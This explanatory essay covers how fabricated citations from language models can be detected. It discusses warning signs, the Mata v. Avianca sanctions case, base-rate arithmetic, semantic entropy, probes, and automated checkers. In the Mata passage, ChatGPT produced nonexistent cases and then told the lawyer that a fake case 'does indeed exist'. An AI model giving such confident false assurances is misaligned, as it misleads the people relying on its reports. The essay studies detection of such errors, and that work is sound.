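Some advice warns readers about details that are too neat. LLRX's *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian* argues that real references are "messy", in that the study measured something slightly different from what the writer needs, came out several years ago, and has an author whose name is hard to spell. Its example of an invented reference is "Peterson et al. (2024): Longitudinal Analysis of Remote Work Productivity in Tech Sectors", from a client's white paper in which 31 of 47 citations were hallucinated.

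We can expect this difference because a model that doesn't remember a particular paper will tend to give it a typical title. But researchers choose typical titles too, and some are very general, such as "Deep learning" by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton.

LLRX lists three more signs of this kind. All three rest on practitioners' advice, and the article gives no data on how often any of them is right:

- **Oddly exact percentages**, such as "78.3% of remote workers". This would raise a great many false alarms, because researchers routinely report one decimal place. If 18 of 23 people agree with something, that is 78.3%.
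- **Recent studies of long periods**, such as a 2024 study of the past decade. A researcher can do this quickly with records that already exist.
- **Very broad studies**, such as a survey of 50,000 people in 30 countries. These are expensive but real. The OECD's PISA programme tests hundreds of thousands of students in dozens of countries.

In loose prose, a missing source is probably a better sign of fabrication than an exact percentage. "Studies show that 78.3% of remote workers are more productive" doesn't name a study, so the reader has nothing to look up.

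### Real people in the wrong combination

A model can learn which names are common in a field without learning who worked with whom. *Testing Our Foundations* found a reference that credits David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox with "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be". The title, conference and DOI are correct. The three are prominent in computing education, but they didn't write that paper and published nothing together in 2023.

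An entry on GPTZero's list, again from Park and Cho's paper, lists nine authors for a paper on answering questions with graphs. They include Yi Tay, Byron Wallace and Julian McAuley, all known for work on language or machine learning. GPTZero found a similar title, but no paper with the cited title or those authors.

To spot either error unaided, a reader has to remember who wrote the real paper or know these people's work very well. An unfamiliar team is weak evidence by itself, because researchers often start new collaborations. Some also change their names, so a reader may not recognise a well-known scholar's new name.

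Authors may still be the best field to examine. Of the 30 fabrications in *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 combined a real title with wrong details, and all 17 included invented authors. Seven of them also had at least one correct author, so recognising a name isn't enough. But the 17 out of 17 is partly a result of how the researchers chose references to check. When a title matched a record in the publisher's database, they examined the reference further only if the authors looked wrong, so they would have missed a reference with the right title and authors but an invented year.

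### Sources that say exactly what the argument needs

LLRX also warns about sources that are too convenient. *Mata v. Avianca* shows where that convenience can come from. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

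Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, describes how Steven Schwartz, who did the research, turned to ChatGPT because he had limited access to federal cases through his firm's legal database. Schwartz first told it to "argue that" bankruptcy pauses the time limit, then asked for case law "in support", for specific holdings, and for more cases. ChatGPT supplied them, and six of the decisions that he and his colleague later filed did not exist.

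The cases fitted Schwartz's argument because he had put it in his request. But real sources also usually support the claims they accompany, since that is why people cite them. Readers who suspected every helpful source would doubt most of a good bibliography.

Convenient support is a stronger sign of fabrication when it is also surprising, as when several courts seem to have decided a narrow point that a proper search couldn't settle. The evidence for convenience as a general sign is still mainly practitioners' advice and a few cases like this one.

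A warning also helps only if the reader acts on it. Schwartz searched for the full text of one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He told the court that he had thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to access. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist".

### Reasoning that fails when read closely

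Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find most of the cases, and the court ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies. In April 2023, they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Judge Castel wrote that the documents had some traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions". Schwartz said that the case captions, the judges' names, the detailed facts and the authentic-sounding legal analysis had made the cases look reliable. He had an interest in saying so, and Castel found that his shifting explanations damaged his credibility.

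"Varghese" fell apart when Castel read it. Some of its faults need no legal knowledge to see, while others appear only in court records:

| What a reader needs | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Only the text | A claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. His Chapter 7 bankruptcy later becomes a Chapter 13 one, which is a different procedure. Many quotation marks have no partner, and the opinion stops without a conclusion. |
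| Knowledge of the law | The legal analysis is "gibberish". The opinion relies on several real decisions that don't discuss the point it cites them for, and it attributes one of them to the wrong court. |
| A search of the records | The docket number belongs to another case. The cited page falls partway through a different decision. The court's clerk found no party called Varghese since electronic filing began there in 2010. |

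Castel concluded that anyone who read just the opening passages would have seen that they were inconsistent and made no sense. The other invented opinions had similar faults. "Miller" applied the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on international flights, to a crash on a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. "Petersen" confused the District of Columbia with Washington state and cited itself as precedent.

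A model writes each passage to follow naturally from the text before it, but it can still lose track of the facts over several pages. A long fabrication therefore has more chances to contradict itself than a short one. A made-up reference or package name contains no reasoning, so a reader can't catch it by looking for contradictions.

The citations were much better made than the opinions. For eight of the invented citations to printed law reports, Castel identifies the real decision at that volume and page and gives its year. All eight years match those in the invented citations, so a lawyer who compared volumes with years would have found nothing wrong.

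The "Varghese" panel included Patrick Higginbotham, a judge from a different federal appeals court. This looks like a mistake, but a real decision could have the same feature because these courts sometimes borrow judges from each other.

It's hard to say how much reflection contributed here. Two searches had already failed before anyone outside Mata's legal team saw the text, so Castel had good reason to think the opinions were fake when he read them. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the filings, saw the same text and testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. Current models also keep long documents much more consistent than a chatbot from early 2023 could, so a "Varghese" fabricated today would probably contain fewer contradictions.

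### The EFL reference, field by field

The invented reference in Park and Cho's paper has four fields to examine but no reasoning. It lists Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang as authors, 2021 as the year, "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks" as the title, and arXiv:2107.13586 as the number.

The title is the most suspicious part. It doesn't explain what "EFL" stands for, and if the obvious guess, "efficient few-shot learning", is right, the title would be redundant because it already includes that phrase. "A single transformer for all tasks" is also a big claim for a paper that a specialist has never heard of.

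The real EFL paper is "Entailment as Few-Shot Learner", which Sinong Wang and four colleagues posted on arXiv in April 2021. The "E" stands for entailment because the method turns each task into asking whether one sentence follows from another. The number in the reference belongs to a different paper, "Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict", in which Pengfei Liu and colleagues survey ways of prompting language models.

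| Field | What a careful reader could suspect unaided | What the two real papers show |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The first three are well known, but the last two are less familiar. A specialist might remember that Hendrycks has written with Dawn Song and wonder about "Daniel". | None of the five wrote either paper. |
| Title | It seems to repeat itself, and it makes a very broad claim. | Neither paper has this title, and "EFL" stands for something else. |
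| arXiv number | Nothing. It has the right form and agrees with the year. | It belongs to the survey. |
| Year | Nothing. | It is right for both papers. |

A careful reader could therefore have doubted two of the four fields. Both doubts are weak, since real papers sometimes have clumsy titles and unfamiliar authors. These doubts would justify a search but not an accusation. Someone who already knew the real EFL paper would have had a much stronger reason for doubt, because the title gets the name of the method wrong.

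The real papers also suggest where the pieces of the reference came from. Even if 100 of the roughly 15,000 papers posted that month were about prompting or few-shot learning, a random serial number would lead to one of them less than 1% of the time. Many papers on language models cite this survey, so the model more likely reproduced its number from training data than generated a valid one by chance. The acronym, subject and year all fit the real EFL paper, so a specialist might guess which paper the reference was meant to cite. The surname Wang also fits, but it is common enough to be a coincidence.

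### How often a suspicious item is a fabrication

Suppose a sign appears in 80% of fabrications and only 5% of real items. It would be an excellent sign, probably better than any of those above. Suppose also that 0.5% of the references a reader sees are fabrications.

Of 10,000 references, 50 would be fabrications, and 40 of those would show the sign. About 498 of the 9,950 real references would also show it. If she judged every reference with the sign to be a fabrication, she would be right 40 times out of 538, or about 7% of the time.

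The same sign is worth far more where fabrications are common:

| Share of fabrications | Items with the sign that are fabrications | Items without the sign that are fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 74% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

The top row is roughly what a reader might find in published conference papers. The 15% row is close to the estimate from Naser's audit for references taken straight from models without search. A generic title should therefore worry someone reading a chatbot's answer much more than someone reading a journal. A lawyer who finds one invented case in a brief should treat the remaining cases as if they came from a lower row.

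Two signs together are stronger evidence than one. If a second sign were equally good and independent of the first, about 56% of items with both would be fabrications, even in the top row. But only 64% of fabrications would have both signs. The signs also might not be independent, since a carelessly typed reference to a real paper can easily have several faults.

*Testing Our Foundations* found a similar proportion in practice. Its researchers identified 464 suspicious references, of which 30 (6%) were fabrications. They found most of the 464 by comparing references with databases, which should work better than judging by appearance.

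Real items can look odd for many reasons. One reference in the audit gives its author as "CC Taskforce" and ends with "November 2020", but the curriculum report it cites is real. Another leaves out two of a paper's six authors, both from the middle of the list.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a real court order contained an impossible date. On 11 April 2023, the court ordered LoDuca to file copies of the cases by 18 April 2022. Castel later pointed out the wrong year in a footnote. A reader who took impossible dates as proof of fabrication would have rejected this order and, if the rest of the text had been better written, accepted the fabricated "Varghese".

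### Signs learned from fabrications that somebody caught

People can describe only the fabrications they know about. If they caught those because of a visible flaw, that flaw will seem more typical of fabrications than it is.

Suppose half of 1,000 fabrications have a visible flaw, and readers catch 40% of those (200) and 5% of the rest (25). Anyone who studied only the 225 caught fabrications would find that 89% had a visible flaw and might conclude that fabrications are usually easy to recognise. Of the 775 that readers missed, only 39% would have a visible flaw.

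This bias probably affects practitioners' advice most, because a librarian remembers the references that made her suspicious. It should affect GPTZero's list less, because a search can expose a fabrication that looks perfect.

Searching introduces a different bias, though, because a fabrication that closely resembles a real paper may match that paper's record and go undetected. The list therefore probably contains too high a share of references that resemble no real paper. GPTZero told Fortune that its tool is more than 99% accurate, but this is the seller's own figure. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how many fabrications the tool misses, because a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate when 99.5% of references are real.

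The signs may also go out of date. If developers and authors remove the fabrications that people know how to recognise, the ones that remain will look more like real references. For example, it is easy to filter out a fabricated reference credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe", but not one credited to a team of real urologists.

### Reading closely or leaving the page

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) suggests that skilled readers can do badly when they rely on close reading. Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. All of them could click on links and search the web.

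In one task, participants compared two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members and publishes a leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article on bullying looked scientific, with an abstract, a medical author and a list of references. In another task, they judged a website about the minimum wage created by a public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries.

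| Group | Score for judging the College (out of 2) | Score for judging the minimum wage site (out of 4) | Average time before leaving the College's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 3.3 | 32 seconds |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.3 | 88 seconds |
| Students | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 seconds |

The times for historians and students exclude the two historians and nine students who never left the page. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the Academy and the College, and 60% of the students chose the College.

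Seven of the ten historians mentioned the College's reference list as a sign that the article was trustworthy. One remarked that the footnotes "all seem like perfectly credible sources". But four of the ten references were not to journal articles; two led to Yahoo News blogs, one to an online dictionary and one to an advocacy group. The historians mostly seem to have responded to the list's general appearance, though reading it more closely might have helped.

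One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds and spent over a minute finding out who ran it. When he returned to the article, he noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and recognised it as a coded objection to programmes that protect gay students. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. He knew from his search what to look for, so close reading worked better afterwards.

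The study was small, and Wineburg told Stanford News (2017) that the participants were "the opposite of a random sample", since the researchers chose people they expected to be skilled. The scoring also favoured people who left the page, because full marks on the minimum wage task required identifying the firm behind the site, which the site didn't mention. Most importantly, the study used real pages with hidden agendas, whereas a fabricated reference cites something that doesn't exist.

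The last difference probably makes the lesson stronger for references. One search is usually enough to find out whether a paper exists, while finding out who funds a website can take several searches and some judgement. A reader who spends two minutes wondering about "Daniel Song" could have searched for the title in ten seconds.

When there are too many items to look up, reflection can still help a reader decide where to start. With the illustrative sign above and a base rate of 0.5%, a reader who looked up only the suspicious references would make about 13 searches for each fabrication she found, compared with about 200 if she picked references at random. Checking only the suspicious references would still miss a fifth of the fabrications, so a judge who means to rely on a case should look it up even if nothing about it seems wrong.

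## Signs that show only across repeated answers or many items

A single invented reference usually gives a careful reader little evidence that it is fake. Asking the model again or comparing thousands of references provides more. Asking again differs from both reflecting on the reference and looking it up, because it adds information from outside the reference without consulting a record of what exists.

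### Asking the same question again

Naser put the same requests to each of ten models three times. Citations that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or more runs. The match rate also rose with the number of models that gave a title, from 16.5% for one model to 87.4% for two and 95.6% for three or more.

Well-known papers recur across repeated answers more often than invented ones, probably because a well-known paper has one title that takes a large share of the model's probability, while inventions are spread over thousands of possible titles. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving a particular real paper in any run and a 5% chance of giving a particular invented one. If the real paper turns up at all in three runs, it has about a 90% chance of turning up at least twice, compared with about 5% for the invented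 one.

Obscure papers do much worse on this test. A real paper with a 20% chance of being cited in each run would turn up again only about 21% of the time. A researcher who kept only repeated citations would lose much of the less famous literature, which models already under-cite. The confirmed works in Naser's audit had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in those fields has 50 to 100. Repetition also doesn't prove that a citation is real, since one in nine repeated citations still matched nothing.

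Naser's figures may also make the method look better than it is. In some prompts, the model had to pick five papers from a supplied list, and the audit's total of 69,557 citations seems to include those answers. Models would repeat a listed paper, and agree with each other on it, because they were copying it. Naser doesn't say whether the figures for repetition and agreement exclude these answers.

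Naser reports that 74.1% of citations were unconfirmed when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for seminal ones, yet the rate for all citations was only 41.7%. Including citations chosen from a list in the overall rate would explain the difference. The prompts asked for at least eight papers from memory or five from a list. If there were equal numbers of each kind of answer, and nearly every listed paper was real, the overall rate would be about 40%. Naser's rates for individual models would then understate how often those models went wrong from memory.

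None of the answers in the audit's control condition contained a formal citation, but the models had instructions not to cite any papers. The result therefore can't show that models invent references only when someone asks for them.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models, so they may well share mistakes.

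Package names are the main counter-evidence, since a model often invents the same name repeatedly and different models invent some of the same ones. A package name is short, and the obvious name for a tool that ought to exist can have most of the probability whether or not anyone has registered it. A paper's title is longer and can vary far more, but an invented reference that many papers have copied might still recur for the same reason as a real one.

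### Measuring how far answers disagree

Counting exact repeats works for titles but not for prose, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues instead ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which they can test with another language model. "3 July" and "the third of July" would go into one group.

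The simplest version then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If eight give one date and two give another, H is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so its H was 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

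A high value suggests that the model is guessing. A low value doesn't show that the answer is true, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. The method should therefore be better at catching errors in arbitrary details, such as birthdays and page numbers, than errors that many people have written down.

Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, a much simpler version of this idea, declines to answer whenever two answers disagree. In 2026, it still prevented many wrong answers from leading models.

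### Asking who wrote it

A year before Farquhar and colleagues published their method, Agrawal and colleagues had used consistency to test references. Their direct test asks the model whether a reference exists, ten times in each of three wordings, and takes the share of "yes" answers. Their indirect test borrows from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions:

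1. Ask the model who wrote the reference, in three separate sessions.
2. Have the model rate how much each pair of author lists overlaps, from 0 to 100%.
3. Average the ratings, and treat a low average as a sign that the reference is invented.

In one example, the model confirmed that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. But it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

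On GPT-4, the indirect test had an AUC of 0.878 and the best direct wording had 0.887, so neither was clearly better. The indirect test did better on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two tests worked best on every model but still did poorly on the weaker ones. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

Separate sessions matter because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes GPT-4 wrongly claiming that 9677 isn't prime and supporting this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 isn't a factor of 9677. The tendency to stay consistent may partly explain why ChatGPT assured Schwartz that *Varghese* existed.

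The indirect test can fail when an invented title has an obvious author. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman. They wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research", so the answers were consistent but wrong. The test can also reject a real paper if the model recalls the title but not the authors.

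Looking titles up was cheaper and more accurate than running the tests. All the tests on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74, or seven cents a title, while the Bing searches cost 2.5 cents each. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are "impractically expensive" and that consulting an index would detect more. They were more interested in what the tests might reveal about hallucinations that nobody can easily look up.

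### Reading the model's internal state

Asking several times is slow because the model has to write a new answer each time. A probe, which is a small classifier, needs only one answer. Researchers train it on the model's internal activity, using answers they already know to be right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues' *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two methods by training a probe to estimate semantic entropy without repeated answers.

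In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references on computer science topics from nine open models and checked each field of every reference against OpenAlex and then the web. They trained a separate probe for each field on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and tested each probe on topics that weren't in its training data.

Each probe detected errors in its own field well, with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92. On other fields, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing, so a probe that detects invented titles is almost no help with invented authors. The signal for familiar names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma was more general, since it responded to several kinds of name. But it responded to names in the user's question, while these probes detect errors in the model's own output.

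Some of the probes may detect something simpler than a gap in the model's knowledge. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, where the model has done little processing. This probe may mostly have learned that references with certain years are wrong more often.

Chen and colleagues also identified 224 components that were more active when the model got titles wrong. Switching them off raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, but each condition had only about 100 references, so the gain of six or seven titles could be chance. Making the components four times as active cut the share to 4.7%, a drop far too large to be chance. But it also left the model with no correct author lists, so the change may have damaged its output generally.

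Probes need access to a model's internal activity, but Chen and colleagues also found a sign that any chatbot user can see. The first two references in a model's list were the most accurate, and accuracy dropped sharply after that. Longer lists were also less accurate. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got 55.2% of the titles right when asked for five references, but 34.4% when asked for 15. The later entries in a long list from a chatbot therefore deserve the most suspicion. An entry's position won't help with a published paper if its authors or their software have sorted the list.

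### Small differences in the text

Naser also tested whether the text of a citation is enough to predict whether it matches a real work. A program measured 27 features of each citation, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and whether the journal's name includes "International". These are four of the five features that worked best by themselves:

| Feature | Confirmed citations | Unconfirmed citations | AUC |
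|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of the cited work | 11.7 years | 10.5 years | 0.619 |
| Average length of the author field | 28.6 characters | 21.3 characters | 0.601 |
| Includes "et al." | 22% | 5% | 0.584 |
| Average number of authors | 2.07 | 1.81 | 0.580 |

None of these would help a reader much. In the audit, 41.7% of all citations were unconfirmed, and the figures for "et al." imply a rate of about 47% among citations without it, so noticing that it was missing would barely change a reader's mind. Finding "et al." would be more informative, since only about 14% of citations with it were unconfirmed. But in a published paper, the journal's style usually determines whether "et al." appears, so she would learn nothing from it there.

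Combining all 27 features worked much better. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.876 because it could learn which combinations of features were suspicious, which nobody could do by eye. A simpler method that mostly adds the features up reached only 0.726.

Naser then trained the classifier on nine models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each model. The AUC averaged 0.834 but ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. Someone checking references from an unknown or newer model couldn't know which of these figures to expect.

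The labels are a bigger problem. The classifier was trained to recognise citations that Naser's matching program hadn't confirmed, and more than half of those were probably real papers with imperfect details. It therefore learned to recognise badly copied citations as well as invented ones, so 0.876 doesn't measure how well it detects fabrications.

Some features may also have influenced the labels. If the software that split citations into fields missed the authors and the year, a real paper with a perfect title would score only 60 of the 80 points it needed and be labeled hallucinated. The classifier's inputs would include those missing fields, so it could use them to predict the label.

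If the audit includes papers that models picked from a supplied list, the classifier may also have learned that list's style, because the copied citations would mostly be real and would tend to share the list's author format.

A fairer test would train the classifier only on citations that models produced from memory and that someone had checked by hand. The score might well be lower, but weak differences in the author field would probably remain. The nine models in Chen and colleagues' study also got the author field wrong more often than any other.

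### Whole reference lists

A model's reference list can differ from what a person would choose even if every reference in it is real. Mobini and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 published papers. They asked it for as many references as the paper had, and it had no access to any database.

They then kept only the suggestions that matched a record in SciSciNet, a large database of research papers. They also removed real references at random until both lists for each paper were the same length. This left 9,218 pairs of lists to compare. Because the study excluded suggestions without a matching record, it tests how a model selects from the existing literature and can't show what gives an invented reference away.

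Mobini and colleagues first looked at which papers in a list cite each other. A classifier that used only this network distinguished GPT-4o's lists from human ones with about 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers shuffled references among papers in the same field, the classifier distinguished the shuffled lists from the human ones about 90% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o's choices weren't random.

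The titles were much more informative. The researchers turned each title into an embedding, a set of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier using the average embedding of each reference list was right about 83% of the time, and one that combined the titles with the network reached 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lists were a little harder to detect than GPT-4o's; for Claude, the average embeddings gave an accuracy of about 77%.

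Titles can suit a paper and still reveal that a model chose them. Suppose that 30% of the references people choose have some harmless property, such as a general title, compared with 40% of those a model chooses. Someone using this property to guess whether a person or a model chose a single reference would be right 55% of the time. Counting how many references in a list of 30 have the property would raise this to about 72%, and an embedding can capture hundreds of such properties at once.

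Earlier studies that Mobini and colleagues cite found several differences of this kind. Models prefer highly cited papers, prestigious journals, recent work, shorter titles and smaller teams of authors. People also make some of these choices, so none of them would look wrong in a single reference.

A reference list chosen by a model can therefore be semantically plausible to a human reader and still differ clearly, in statistical terms, from lists chosen by people. Evidence that a model chose a list is a reason to check it, because models also produce references that don't exist. But it doesn't identify which entries to doubt, and every entry may be real. The classifiers also learned from thousands of labelled lists from the same model, which an editor with one manuscript doesn't have.

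### Automated checkers and their false alarms

Looking references up automatically avoids having to guess from appearances, but the software makes many mistakes of its own. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified each reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic:

| Checker | Problematic references caught (of 33) | False alarms (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
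|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Even the most cautious checker wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. The causes included papers missing from the databases and errors in extracting text from PDFs. Fabrications are much rarer in most published reference lists than in this sample, so nearly every flag there would be a false alarm.

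The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. "Problematic" also covers wrong DOIs and venues, so not all of them were fabrications. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one group of language technology conferences, which may explain some of its errors on other documents.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, ran a much larger test, comparing their own checker with GPTZero's and with several general models. One set of references came from real manuscripts and public records and included 467 fakes. The other contained clean entries from bibliographic databases and fakes that the researchers made by altering such entries:

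| Checker | Real-world fakes caught (of 467) | False alarms, real-world references (of 2,889) | False alarms, clean entries (of 3,586) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' checker | 444 | 149 (5%) | 136 (4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 (48%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 | 412 (14%) | 511 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 | 756 (26%) | 3,364 (94%) |
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 (47%) | 623 (17%) |

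Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent. GPTZero did catch 72% of the fakes in both, but false alarm rates differed. GPT-5.2 accepted every clean entry but rejected nearly half of the genuine real-world references, so a developer who tested it only on clean entries would have thought it never raised a false alarm.

Shi and colleagues found that general models didn't reliably run searches when told to, and that it was often unclear where their evidence came from. A chatbot that confidently answers "fake" may therefore not have searched at all.

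GPTZero's claim of more than 99% accuracy is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' finding that it flagged 47% of genuine references as fake. Shi and colleagues built a competing system, so neither side is neutral. They also count a reference as fake if it lists the wrong authors for a real paper, which GPTZero's definition may treat differently in some cases.

Their own checker did best. In a set of real-world references where about 14% were fake, 75% of its flags were right. If only 0.5% were fake, as in many published papers, about one flag in 12 would be right at the same error rates. The Decoder reported better results, probably from an earlier version of the study, in which the checker caught all 467 fakes and raised 100 false alarms.

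False alarms can't show up in a test that contains no real references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that flagged 94 of the 100 references on GPTZero's NeurIPS list. This is a good detection rate, but a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The checker labelled 66 references as likely hallucinated and 28 as partly matching. These counts are close to Ansari's 66 total fabrications and 27 partial corruptions, but the researchers don't claim that the two sets of labels agree reference by reference, so the similar totals are weak support for Ansari's categories.

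Misread flags can also distort estimates of how common fabrication is. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) classes 17.0% of the citations in 50 AI survey papers as "phantoms", but attributes nearly all of them to garbled text or broken links. Only 48, or 0.9% of all the citations, resembled nothing on record. İlter still uses the 17.0% figure to predict that half of all sound citations could be lost in about four generations of surveys.

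Even 0.9% isn't a firm estimate. İlter's program put a citation in the "garbled text" group if its best match was between 25% and 50% similar. An invented title that shared some words with a real one could easily fall in that range. On the other hand, some of the 48 may be real reports or web pages that the databases don't cover.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) proposes a checker, CiteTracer, that can label a reference "potential" as well as "real" or "hallucinated" and reports which fields match. Three verdicts fit the evidence better than a choice between real and fake, because a wrong page number only needs correcting and a person should search for any paper that software can't find. The distinction matters more as conferences start to penalise authors, who could lose a publication over a real reference if nobody checks the software's verdict. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organisers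 of ACL 2026, a leading language technology conference, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers and issued a statement on rejecting such papers.
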